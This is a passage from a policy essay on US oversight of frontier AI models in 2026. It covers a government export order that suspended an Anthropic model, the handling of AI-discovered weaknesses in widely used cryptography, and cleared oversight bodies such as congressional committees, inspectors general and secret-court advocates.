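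Officials heard from Amazon, other companies and the two developers. None of the published accounts mentions anyone who spoke for patients, small businesses or foreign users. Consultation on Fable 5 was also narrow within the government. Kessler said that his bureau did not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. Members of Congress learned about the order after it was issued. Two Democrats and two Republicans then sent Lutnick twelve questions, including what evidence he had and who would decide when access could resume (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). European officials complained that they now depended on decisions made in Washington.

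### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department usually sets these requirements in published rules, but it can also impose one on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter. Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

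That breadth is one legal weakness, because the letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not explain what military intelligence use the models made possible. The letter also cited a power to set temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

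A harder question is what Anthropic would be exporting. Rozenshtein separates three possibilities:

- **The weights.** These are the billions of numbers that make up a model. They are clearly technology, but customers never receive them, because the model runs on computers that Anthropic controls. A rule about weights would mainly affect the company's foreign staff.
- **The answers.** Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, so instructions for building a hacking tool might count. But the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.
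- **Access to the running model.** This is what the order cut off, and the law is least clear here.

In 2016 Commerce said that potential access to technology does not count as a release, and the department treats cloud computing as a service outside export controls. Fable 5 users see only the model's replies. The government could respond that a foreign rival can collect millions of replies and train its own model on them, but the Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough to count as a release. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners in the United States already exclude compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

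Rozenshtein still finds the government's legal theory plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Sending a model's weights abroad fits the idea of an export much better than answering a question does, but the rules exempt some software that is already widely available. A company that published its weights for anyone to download might therefore escape control, even though this is the only kind of release that nobody can undo.

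### Notice, reasons and review

The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the general statute that requires federal agencies to consult the public on new rules and allows courts to review their actions. The four House members pointed out that the act has its own process for identifying emerging technologies, which includes public notice and consultation between agencies, and asked whether Commerce had followed it. Kessler told the committee that these letters do not necessarily go through the same process as licences. The department therefore owes a company very little process before sending it one, although the company can still ask a court to rule that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

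Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, the legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued the US government on June 23. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond the law. A week later the government withdrew the licence requirement.

Courts often dismiss a case as moot when the government has dropped the disputed policy. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed a company's challenge to the State Department's policy of denying it export licences after the department dropped that policy. If judges treat AI cases the same way, officials could shut down a model for several weeks and restore it before any court decided whether they had the power to shut it down.

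### Free speech

American courts presume that rules requiring government permission to publish are unconstitutional, and officials need very strong reasons to overcome that presumption. In the 1990s the digital-rights group EFF fought export controls on encryption software and helped establish that computer code can be protected speech. EFF thinks controls on AI models raise the same problem.

Anthropic's best argument under export law, that customers never see the model's code, weakens the comparison. Customers who never see the code can hardly complain of losing the chance to read it. The free-speech claim would have to rest on the model's answers, or on what people want to write with its help, and it is unsettled how far the Constitution protects either. *The Once And Future Fable #5* points out that many lawful regulations also restrict speech in some way. Calling a model speech would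 therefore not exempt it from regulation.

In *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, speechmap makes a similar complaint about the new classifier, calling it the first government-negotiated speech boundary in a frontier model and objecting that no published standard governs it. The objection is strongest if officials insisted on blocking harmless answers, and much weaker if they only checked a safeguard that Anthropic had designed on its own.

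An order forbidding a company to publish its test results would face a stronger legal challenge than an order to stop selling access, because a written report is plainly speech. The government would have to show why releasing the report would be unsafe. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Commerce tried to silence Anthropic, which described the order publicly the same day. However, a company that signs a non-disclosure agreement in return for early government testing has agreed to keep quiet, and the public has no contract under which it could demand disclosure.

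### Whether this amounts to licensing

When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the approval of GPT-5.6, a White House official denied that any approval had been given. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The June 2 order supports the official's statement, since its section on testing models does not authorise a mandatory licence.

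The denial is wrong for Fable 5. For two weeks or more, Anthropic needed a licence, in the ordinary legal sense, to let a foreigner use either model. Lutnick later announced that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer does not follow the order's voluntary path.

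OpenAI's case is less clear. No law required it to delay GPT-5.6, and it had been working with officials since before Anthropic's shutdown. But it agreed to the limits two weeks after the government forced its main rival's best models offline. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the programme is "voluntary" in name only. It describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives one political party early access to a model before an election and refuses the other. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, also calls the arrangement informal licensing and says it lacks consistent rules. The administration can reply that a company may cooperate because it shares the concern, or because testing helps it find faults before its customers do.

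The two cases show that officials can stop a commercial model within hours without publishing their evidence, and that a private request can delay a launch. They cannot show how often this happens, because a company might quietly accept a request without the press reporting it. They also do not show how officials apply the framework they finished in August to later models. Anthropic refused to withdraw a model it was already selling, and OpenAI accepted a delay, so neither case shows what officials would do to a company that refused to delay a launch.

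## The encryption weaknesses announced in December 2026

In the months before December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were testing unreleased models when each company discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that internet users rely on. Both companies told the US government. On December 2, federal agencies warned the public without naming the systems at risk. Three days later, the companies confirmed their role, also without naming the systems.

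Cryptography scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It also produces digital signatures, which show who wrote a message or a piece of software. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) lists bank logins, phone calls, Wi-Fi and city power grids among the things that rely on it. Most systems for agreeing on a key over the internet use a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. A weakness in the mathematics is a quicker way to reverse it. In RSA, for example, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering them from the product is hard. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a calculation on the points of a curve, and its keys are much shorter than RSA's.

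A new attack on encryption can be a major result for cryptographers and still be too slow for a thief to use. The best publicly known attack by an ordinary computer on a typical 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2^128 steps. Suppose a model found one that took 2^100. Cryptographers would call the curve broken, because the new attack is about 270 million times faster, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need 40,000 years. If the attack took only 2^70 steps, the same machine would finish in 20 minutes. The public does not know which of these hypothetical cases is closer to the truth.

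### Warnings that differed in tone

Rumours began before any official announcement. According to a timeline in the blogger thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on November 25 that AI companies almost certainly had undisclosed cryptographic "bombshells". Four days later the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on a forthcoming Anthropic paper, posted its title in scrambled form. By the next morning someone had unscrambled it.

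That paper was one of four that Anthropic published on November 30. They concern lattices, grids of points in many dimensions, which are the basis of two US standards for post-quantum cryptography (methods meant to resist future quantum computers). MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that Anthropic's attack fell far short of breaking either standard. The companies had privately reported different weaknesses, but *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) observes that people confused these with Anthropic's attack.

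On December 2 the NSA (2026) told the operators of the government's classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It described the new discoveries, alongside quantum computing, as a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director jointly told the public that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes both statements, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* calls the joint one "more anodyne".

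Both statements can be true. Military networks carry information that must stay secret for decades, so a slow-moving danger is already urgent for them. Medical records must stay private for decades too, but a hospital manager who read only the joint statement could reasonably have decided to wait.

NIST, which sets the civilian standards, posted a short statement late on December 3. It reaffirmed its confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring the older ones, but Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* notes that the agency gave no new dates. Soghoian adds that NIST named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private findings.

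Bitcoin relies on an elliptic curve to stop people spending each other's coins, and the NSA had not said whether the discoveries affected that curve, so investors had to guess. News reports reproduced in Halligan's *All your BTC are hackable???* put Bitcoin's price at about $41,700 late on December 4. It then recovered a little, but was still about 16.5% lower than a day earlier. Falling technology shares and forced selling contributed, so the encryption scare explains only part of the drop. Shares in cybersecurity companies rose, according to Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026).

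### What the companies disclosed and withheld

On December 5 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, which is still the fullest first-hand account of the discoveries.

| Subject | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Systems at risk | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but not NIST's post-quantum standards | The names of the algorithms |
| The weaknesses | They lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed | The methods, the computing power an attack would need, and whether it would need a quantum computer |
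| Discovery | Each company made its own, in "recent months" | The exact dates, and whether both found the same weaknesses |
| Danger | No immediate threat to the public | The evidence for that judgment |
| Access | The companies have told the US government and restricted access to the findings | Who else knows |
| Response | Everyone should move to post-quantum cryptography | Which older systems the discoveries make most urgent to replace |

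The most informative disclosure may be that both companies are bringing forward the switch of their own systems from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, and will finish critical systems sooner. Federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, until the end of 2031 to change those systems' signatures, and until 2035 for most of the rest. The companies that know the flaws are moving more than three years ahead of the government's published deadlines. They have modern systems, skilled engineers and valuable secrets, so their haste does not prove that an attack is close. But moving this fast is expensive, which makes it better evidence than a verbal reassurance.

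The NSA advised operators to find and remove several methods that it does not approve for national security systems, including some that are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, and suggested larger versions of RSA as a stopgap. It did not say that any of these methods was broken, but Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the list that the discovery might be a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was broken. Google and Mozilla announced on December 3 that they were moving away from P-256.

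Others gave different advice. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and suggested assuming that RSA was at risk as well. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. A technician at a rural hospital, unlike an expert, would have had little idea whom to believe.

### The NSA's reported request

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to an AFP story in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The NSA did not immediately respond to AFP. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of German and British reporting, describes a narrower request that only tightly defined teams do such work, in close coordination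 with the agency. According to the Turkish article *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, Axios reported that the NSA had also asked Google, but it was not known which companies had complied.

A full suspension would slow the discovery of new flaws at these companies, which could be good or bad. The narrower version would let the work continue but give the NSA an early look at every result, which would help its spying as well as its defensive work.

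The companies' joint statement did not mention the request, but it defended the research. The companies wrote that they test models before release to learn what the models can do, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP took the statement as a sign that the tests were continuing. The panel that reviewed the lattice papers wants companies to share more, including which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. These negative results could help a hospital's suppliers decide which systems to trust, and a long suspension would produce fewer such results.

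Continuing is also risky, because any attack that a company discovers could be stolen. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises this concern and notes that AI companies have recently proved vulnerable to hacking. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

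### How finders and makers handle an ordinary flaw

Security researchers normally follow a practice called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in, say, a hospital's appointment software tells its maker privately. The maker confirms the problem and writes a fix, and the two agree on when to publish the flaw, often about 90 days after the report. The deadline presses a maker that would rather do nothing. If attackers start using the flaw, the finder may publish early so that people can protect themselves.

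When many products share a flaw, more people need to know about it before it becomes public. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky discovered a serious weakness in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. He met in secret with several companies and volunteer groups that made software for that system, and they released their fixes on the same day in July. He had hoped to keep the details quiet for about a month while people installed the fixes, but other researchers worked out the details and published them within two weeks.

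Kaminsky's case is a fairly close precedent for the December discoveries, but the software makers in his case could repair their products in a few months, and their fix did not immediately reveal the details of the attack. A weakness in the mathematics of an elliptic curve affects every product that uses the curve, even if its programmers made no mistakes, and no single maker can repair it. The remedy is to stop using the curve. Telling the world to do that would reveal most of what the companies are trying to hide, and Valsorda's reading of the NSA guidance shows that a careful reader can infer a lot from little information.

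Replacement is also slow. Some devices have cryptography built into their hardware or basic software, and the NSA warns that these may be difficult or impossible to update. Their owners may have to buy new ones.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a product's maker about an unknown flaw or keep it for spying, law enforcement or military operations. Under the charter the White House published in November 2017, an agency submits a newly discovered, unpublished flaw to a secretariat run by the NSA, which notifies the other agencies. A review board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it cannot. An agency that disputes the result can appeal to the National Security Council.

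The 2017 charter gives seats on the board to:

- the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the President's budget;
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA;
- the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Justice, which bring in the NSA, Cyber Command, the Secret Service and the FBI;
- the departments of Commerce, Energy, State and the Treasury.

The health department has no permanent seat, though an agency with a stake in a particular flaw can join the discussion. The board has no members from Congress, state governments or patients' groups. Members consider how many people use the product, how much harm the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it, whether the maker can fix it, and what intelligence it could yield. The charter presumes that disclosure is in the national interest in the vast majority of cases.

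Soghoian thinks the process nevertheless favours secrecy. He recalls Heartbleed, a bug in a widely used encryption library that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. When it became public in 2014, Bloomberg cited two anonymous sources who said the NSA had known about it for at least two years and had used it. The NSA denied this, and outsiders could not check without access to the agency's records.

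He also doubts that the process covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. The charter requires agencies to report flaws in cryptographic functions that the NSA has approved, but it makes the NSA responsible for handling them. The charter also allows partner agreements, such as non-disclosure agreements with companies, that restrict what the government may reveal. Flaws covered by these agreements can bypass the ordinary discussion, and the June 2026 order provides for non-disclosure terms when agencies examine unreleased models.

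The process is also designed for secrets that the government controls. Here the companies made the discoveries and could have published them, so the government needed their cooperation to keep the discoveries secret. The companies describe "close consultation" with officials on what to disclose and when. Neither their statement nor the NSA's release mentions the equities process, so the public does not know whether the board met to discuss the case.

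The public also does not know whether the NSA had already found these weaknesses, and there is no public evidence that it had. Soghoian considers this the underlying question, because an earlier warning could have allowed a planned move to new cryptography instead of a rushed one. He argues that a decision to keep such a secret should involve people outside the national security establishment.

### How much time silence buys

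A simple calculation with made-up numbers shows what silence can achieve. Suppose that rivals, such as hostile governments, find a flaw at a constant rate of λ (the Greek letter lambda) per year. If λ is 0.5, they find it once every two years on average. The chance that no rival has it after T years is e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718, so the chance that at least one has it is:

1 − e^(−λT)

After six months (T = 0.5), the chance that a rival has the flaw is 22% if λ is 0.5 and 63% if λ is 2.

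The silence during those six months protects a hospital only if someone uses the time to replace its cryptography or the software that contains it. Otherwise, the hospital has just as much work left to do, and a rival may have found the flaw in the meantime.

A warning can make defenders switch faster, but it can also raise λ by alerting rivals that there is a flaw to find. The risk to each organisation depends on λ multiplied by its switching time. In the table, a vague warning raises λ from 0.5 to 0.6, and naming the algorithm raises it to 1. Each cell gives an invented switching time and the chance that a rival gets the flaw before the switch is complete.

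| Organisation | No warning (λ = 0.5) | Vague warning (λ = 0.6) | Algorithm named (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud company | 2 years: 63% | 6 months: 26% | 6 months: 39% |
| Rural hospital with few technicians | 3 years: 78% | 3 years: 83% | 1 year: 63% |
| Clinic with a scanner it cannot update | 3 years: 78% | 3 years: 83% | 3 years: 95% |

The cloud company does best with a vague warning because it employs cryptographers and can replace everything that looks doubtful. The same warning leaves the rural hospital slightly worse off than silence would, because rivals search harder for the weakness while the hospital's staff still don't know what to replace first. The hospital does best if someone names the algorithm, because it can then ask each supplier a precise question. The clinic cannot switch until it buys a new scanner, so publicity makes its position worse unless it persuades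 the clinic to disconnect the scanner from the internet.

If naming the algorithm instead raised λ to 4, the rural hospital's risk would be 98%, worse than under silence. Naming helps an organisation only if it cuts the switching time by a larger factor than it raises λ. The rate is also unlikely to stay constant as models improve. If λ starts at 0.5 and doubles every six months, the chance that a rival has the flaw after a year is 66%, compared with 39% with a constant rate. Two companies separately made discoveries of this kind within months of each other, which suggests that λ is not very low, although they may not have found the same weaknesses.

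Events in December fit the pattern in the table. According to Sabah, officials briefed Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare and Oracle, and the companies asked for more detail. Chris Hickman, a security executive quoted in The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, warned that organisations with few resources may struggle to move fast enough. American and British officials want systems upgraded by the start of 2031, but that date is mainly for big organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Scripps News' *AI advances could threaten the encryption protecting your data*.

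The agencies have promised to give hospitals, banks and other essential services the information they need, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). If they do, a hospital might learn enough to act without a public announcement, but its patients would still depend on it to act. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, so each month of delay may let them collect more.

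### Whether to name the algorithms

The best reason to withhold the names is that naming an algorithm tells every hostile government, and anyone with a capable model, where to look. Defenders can also do much of the necessary work without the names. The NSA's steps, described in iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, are sensible whichever algorithm is weak: listing where an organisation uses cryptography, upgrading the software that secures web connections, installing suppliers' post-quantum updates, and isolating whatever cannot be upgraded.

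However, a small hospital cannot upgrade every system at once. If it knew that one kind of elliptic curve was at risk and RSA was not, it could start with the systems that used that curve. Naming the algorithm would also end some of the rumours. Soghoian worries that panic will push organisations into hurried upgrades that take important systems offline, as the Y2K repairs might have done without years of planning and testing.

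Outsiders also cannot check the claim that there is no immediate threat. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the NSA briefed, has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, but it has published no details either. Anthropic, by contrast, let a panel of cryptographers see drafts of its lattice papers. The panel published its verdict on the same day as the papers, and other researchers could then test the results. Even so, the mathematician Elliot Glazer complained that keeping those papers secret for weeks had caused needless panic.

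Publishing the lattice attack carried little risk because it was harmless at the key sizes in use. If the withheld attacks are practical, or nearly so, publishing the methods could be disastrous, and the companies are right to keep them secret. Withholding the names is harder to justify, especially as experts converge on a guess, because attackers can read the same guesses and secrecy then mostly keeps the names from people who do not follow cryptography.

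The companies could release more than they have so far without revealing the methods. They could name the family of algorithms, give a rough range for the cost of an attack, or let a panel of outside cryptographers check the reassurance confidentially. They could also commit to a publication date, as people who find ordinary security flaws do, and bring it forward if someone else makes the same discovery. Neither the companies nor the government has said when the algorithms will be named.

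## Representatives who are allowed to see the secrets

A cleared representative is someone allowed to see secret material to check a decision or to argue for people who aren't allowed to see it. In the autumn of 2026, such a person could have asked the NSA why hospitals had heard nothing about weaknesses in encryption. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the agency and CAISI since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

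The same article reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei likens this to a "secret regulatory regime", though he thinks officials handled the encryption problem sensibly. He mentions no legislator, judge or watchdog who knew about it at the time.

### Members of Congress

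Of the representatives allowed to see secrets, only members of Congress are elected. Their office entitles them to receive classified information without a security clearance, but in practice most intelligence secrets go only to the House and Senate intelligence committees. Party leaders choose the members of both committees. The National Security Act requires the President to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities.

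In extraordinary circumstances, the President can tell only eight members of Congress about a covert action, a secret operation abroad that the government means to deny. This group, known as the Gang of Eight, consists of the two parties' leaders in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Presidents have also used such restricted briefings for other programmes, including George W. Bush's warrantless wiretapping.

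Senator Jay Rockefeller learned of the wiretapping this way in 2003, and the rules barred him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. He wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme, and he kept a copy in a sealed envelope. A senator briefed under the same rules on a finding about an AI model's capabilities would probably need technical help even more.

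Members who learn a secret can hardly warn anyone. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden said that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how their government was secretly interpreting a surveillance law, but he could not say what the interpretation was. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the NSA's collection of phone records. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, so Wyden could have read the secret aloud in the Senate, at the risk of losing his committee seat. Each chamber also has a procedure for voting to publish classified material, but it can be put to the partisan use that Sagar warns about. In 2018 the House intelligence committee used the House procedure to release a memo in which its Republican majority criticised the FBI. The Democrats' reply came out three weeks later, after the President had at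 first blocked it.

Congress can stop a programme by refusing to pay for it or by changing the law, but both take months. A 30-day model review would be over before most committees could schedule a hearing.

Overseers may also come to share the outlook of the agencies they oversee, which outsiders would find hard to detect. In November 2026 Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, wanted to renew Section 702, a law on collecting foreigners' messages that also sweeps up Americans' messages, before the newly elected Congress took over. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that privacy advocates accused the two of rejecting the will of the voters. Section 702 had lapsed in June, although Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expected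 the surveillance to continue until March 2027 under existing approvals. Voters cannot tell whether the two Democrats have seen secret evidence that the programme works or have spent too long listening to the people who run it.

### What Congress heard about frontier AI in 2026

Much of what Congress is known to have heard about frontier models in 2026 came from the companies. On March 18, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark met privately with members of the House Homeland Security Committee. *Anthropic's Clark Briefs Lawmakers Amid Suit* (Thomas, 2026) reports that they discussed how rivals copy advanced models and only briefly touched on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. On April 23, about two weeks after the announcement of Mythos, Anthropic and OpenAI briefed the committee's staff in separate classified sessions. *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (News,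 2026) calls this one of the first briefings lawmakers had received from the companies on the cyber threats posed by their new models.

At another briefing that month, members saw how models without working safeguards could help someone plan a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger called it "very scary" afterward. A private demonstration can move a legislator, but whoever gives it chooses what to show.

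In June the chair of the committee's cybersecurity panel, Andy Ogles, promised to watch how CISA carried out the new executive order (transcript in Hendrix 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). But the order leaves the determination on models to the NSA director, and the NSA answers mainly to other committees.

Members of the minority party have little power to insist on answers, because normally only the majority can issue a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. In October the senior Democrats on two House committees had to request a closed-door briefing on the use of AI in military operations, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. The Democrats won both chambers in November. Senator Ed Markey then promised to "plant new forests for all of the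 subpoenas we'll be printing", in a post quoted by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

The same roundup describes a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen House members from both parties. When an AI system fails or someone compromises it, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out why. That is sensible, but a caucus has no subpoena power. Ashley Deeks, writing in Just Security, suggests a joint committee on AI with a permanent staff, which would at least give members someone to consult. Some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel in their own chamber because it would take work away from them.

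### Notice to Congress in the pending bills

The office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, says the United States has had no clear and formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model. In June, Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the House, which would require developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department. Earlier that month, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Trahan's office outlines the draft in its *Section-by-Section Summary*. The two representatives later moved the draft's safety rules into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

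| | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer reports | Within 15 days of a critical incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours of a critical incident; within 24 hours to law enforcement if lives are in imminent danger | Within 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent |
| Whether a dangerous ability counts | The summary leaves this open | Not by itself, though it may appear in the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Yes, if it could seriously threaten national security or public safety |
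| Who in Congress hears | The summary mentions no duty to tell Congress of incidents | Everyone gets a yearly anonymised report; four committees get any emergency order within 3 days | Ten leaders and committee chairs, within 48 hours if serious harm is imminent and 30 days otherwise |
| State attorneys general | May choose to receive incident reports | May choose to receive incident reports | No role |

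Moran's bill comes closest to covering the encryption discoveries. It includes abilities that could speed up attacks on "widely used digital infrastructure", so the ten people on its list would probably have learned of the discoveries within 37 days of a company recognising the danger. But Commerce would only have to tell them about each report and would not have to hand it over. The list also omits the committees' senior minority members, so a party that controlled both chambers would have eight of the ten places. In the Congress that begins in January, the President's party would have two. The Gang of Eight, by contrast, always has four members from each party.

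The FRONTIER Act's notices to Congress would mostly concern emergency orders, which Commerce could use to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order and its basis, in unclassified form as far as possible, would go to the two judiciary committees, the Senate commerce committee and the House energy and commerce committee, but not to the intelligence committees. The public would see final orders and decisions to lift an order, but Commerce would not have to publish a provisional order while it was in force. A provisional order could last 45 days, longer than the 18-day shutdown of Fable 5.

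One clause would make these orders the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A quiet request from the NSA to pause research might then be unlawful, unless the agency could argue that the danger was not imminent or that the request restricted nothing.

Neither bill seems likely to pass soon. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that no part of the Great American AI Act had reached the House floor. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Any bill Congress has not passed by early January lapses. The rewrite might also restore the June draft's whistleblower protection. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that the FRONTIER Act lets any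 member of the public report an incident confidentially but does not protect an employee's job.

### Inspectors general and the privacy board

Inspectors general work inside federal agencies, where they investigate waste, abuse and lawbreaking. They can read nearly all of their agency's files, including classified ones, and they report to both the agency's head and Congress. They can recommend changes but cannot order them. The President appoints those at the largest agencies with the Senate's consent. At the Defense Department, the secretary can halt a sensitive investigation but must explain why to Congress.

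An inspector general could usefully check whether the NSA follows its own unpublished rules when it reviews a model, or whether officials favoured a particular company. But inspectors general usually investigate after a decision has been made, and they examine the agency's conduct. If officials lawfully accepted a high risk to patients, an inspector general might have nothing to investigate.

Inspectors general are also easier to remove than the law suggests. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and the reasons that the law requires. A federal judge found in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone, because the President could give notice and dismiss them again.

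The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes across agencies to see whether they protect privacy and liberty. The President appoints its five members, with the Senate's consent, for six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. They can see classified material, and they publish as much of their findings as secrecy allows. In 2014 the board concluded that the NSA's collection of phone records lacked a legal basis, and it found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the programme the next year. The board's report is good evidence that cleared outsiders can contradict an agency in public. It shows less about whether they can uncover a deep secret, because Snowden had already revealed the programme.

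In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members. One seat was already empty, so only one Republican remained, and the board needs three members to make official decisions. Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The law sets the length of a member's term but does not say when the President may end it early. A district judge ruled in May that the board could not do its job if the President could fire members at will, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July while the government appealed. Even a full board would have a limited role in AI, because Congress confined it to counterterrorism.

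### Advocates in secret courts

Unlike an inspector general or a board member, who forms their own view of a secret, an advocate has to argue one side, whatever they think privately.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves spying inside the United States, usually after hearing only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 it refused 11 of nearly 34,000 applications. That makes the court look more lenient than it was, because its presiding judge reported that about a quarter of applications over three months in 2013 had changed substantially after judges raised questions. But no one was assigned to argue against the government.

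In 2015 Congress told the court to keep a list of at least five outside advisers, called amici curiae or friends of the court. A judge is supposed to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge decides that this would be inappropriate. Advisers with a clearance can read the application and other material the judge considers relevant. They cannot tell the target anything, stop the surveillance, or appeal by themselves.

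Advisers have sometimes made a difference. In 2018 they argued that the FBI searched Section 702 data for information about Americans too freely, and the judge found that the bureau had to record such searches and write down its reasons. But the court appoints advisers in only a small share of the hundreds of applications it receives each year. None took part in the four applications to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors or omissions in those applications. A lawyer who had read the underlying files might have noticed some, though advisers usually see only what the judge gives them.

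Britain has gone further. Since 1997, in some immigration and terrorism cases, the government has been able to show a court "closed" evidence that the person concerned may not see. The Attorney General appoints a special advocate, a barrister with a security clearance, to represent that person's interests in the closed part of the case. The advocate can question government witnesses, argue that the evidence is weak, and press the court to disclose more of it.

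Before reading the closed evidence, the advocate may talk freely to the person and their ordinary lawyers. After reading it, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with them. The government learns of any such request, so asking may reveal the advocate's tactics. Suppose the closed evidence places a man at a meeting in Leeds on a Tuesday. He may have been in hospital that day, but the advocate cannot ask him where he was. In 2011, 57 of Britain's 69 special advocates told the government that closed proceedings were inherently unfair, even with their help.

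### The gist

Two judgments in 2009 required the government to tell the excluded person more. The first was *A v United Kingdom*, in which the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of foreigners whom Britain had detained as suspected terrorists after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The court accepted that special advocates could make up for some secrecy, but only if the detainees knew enough about the allegations to give the advocates useful instructions.

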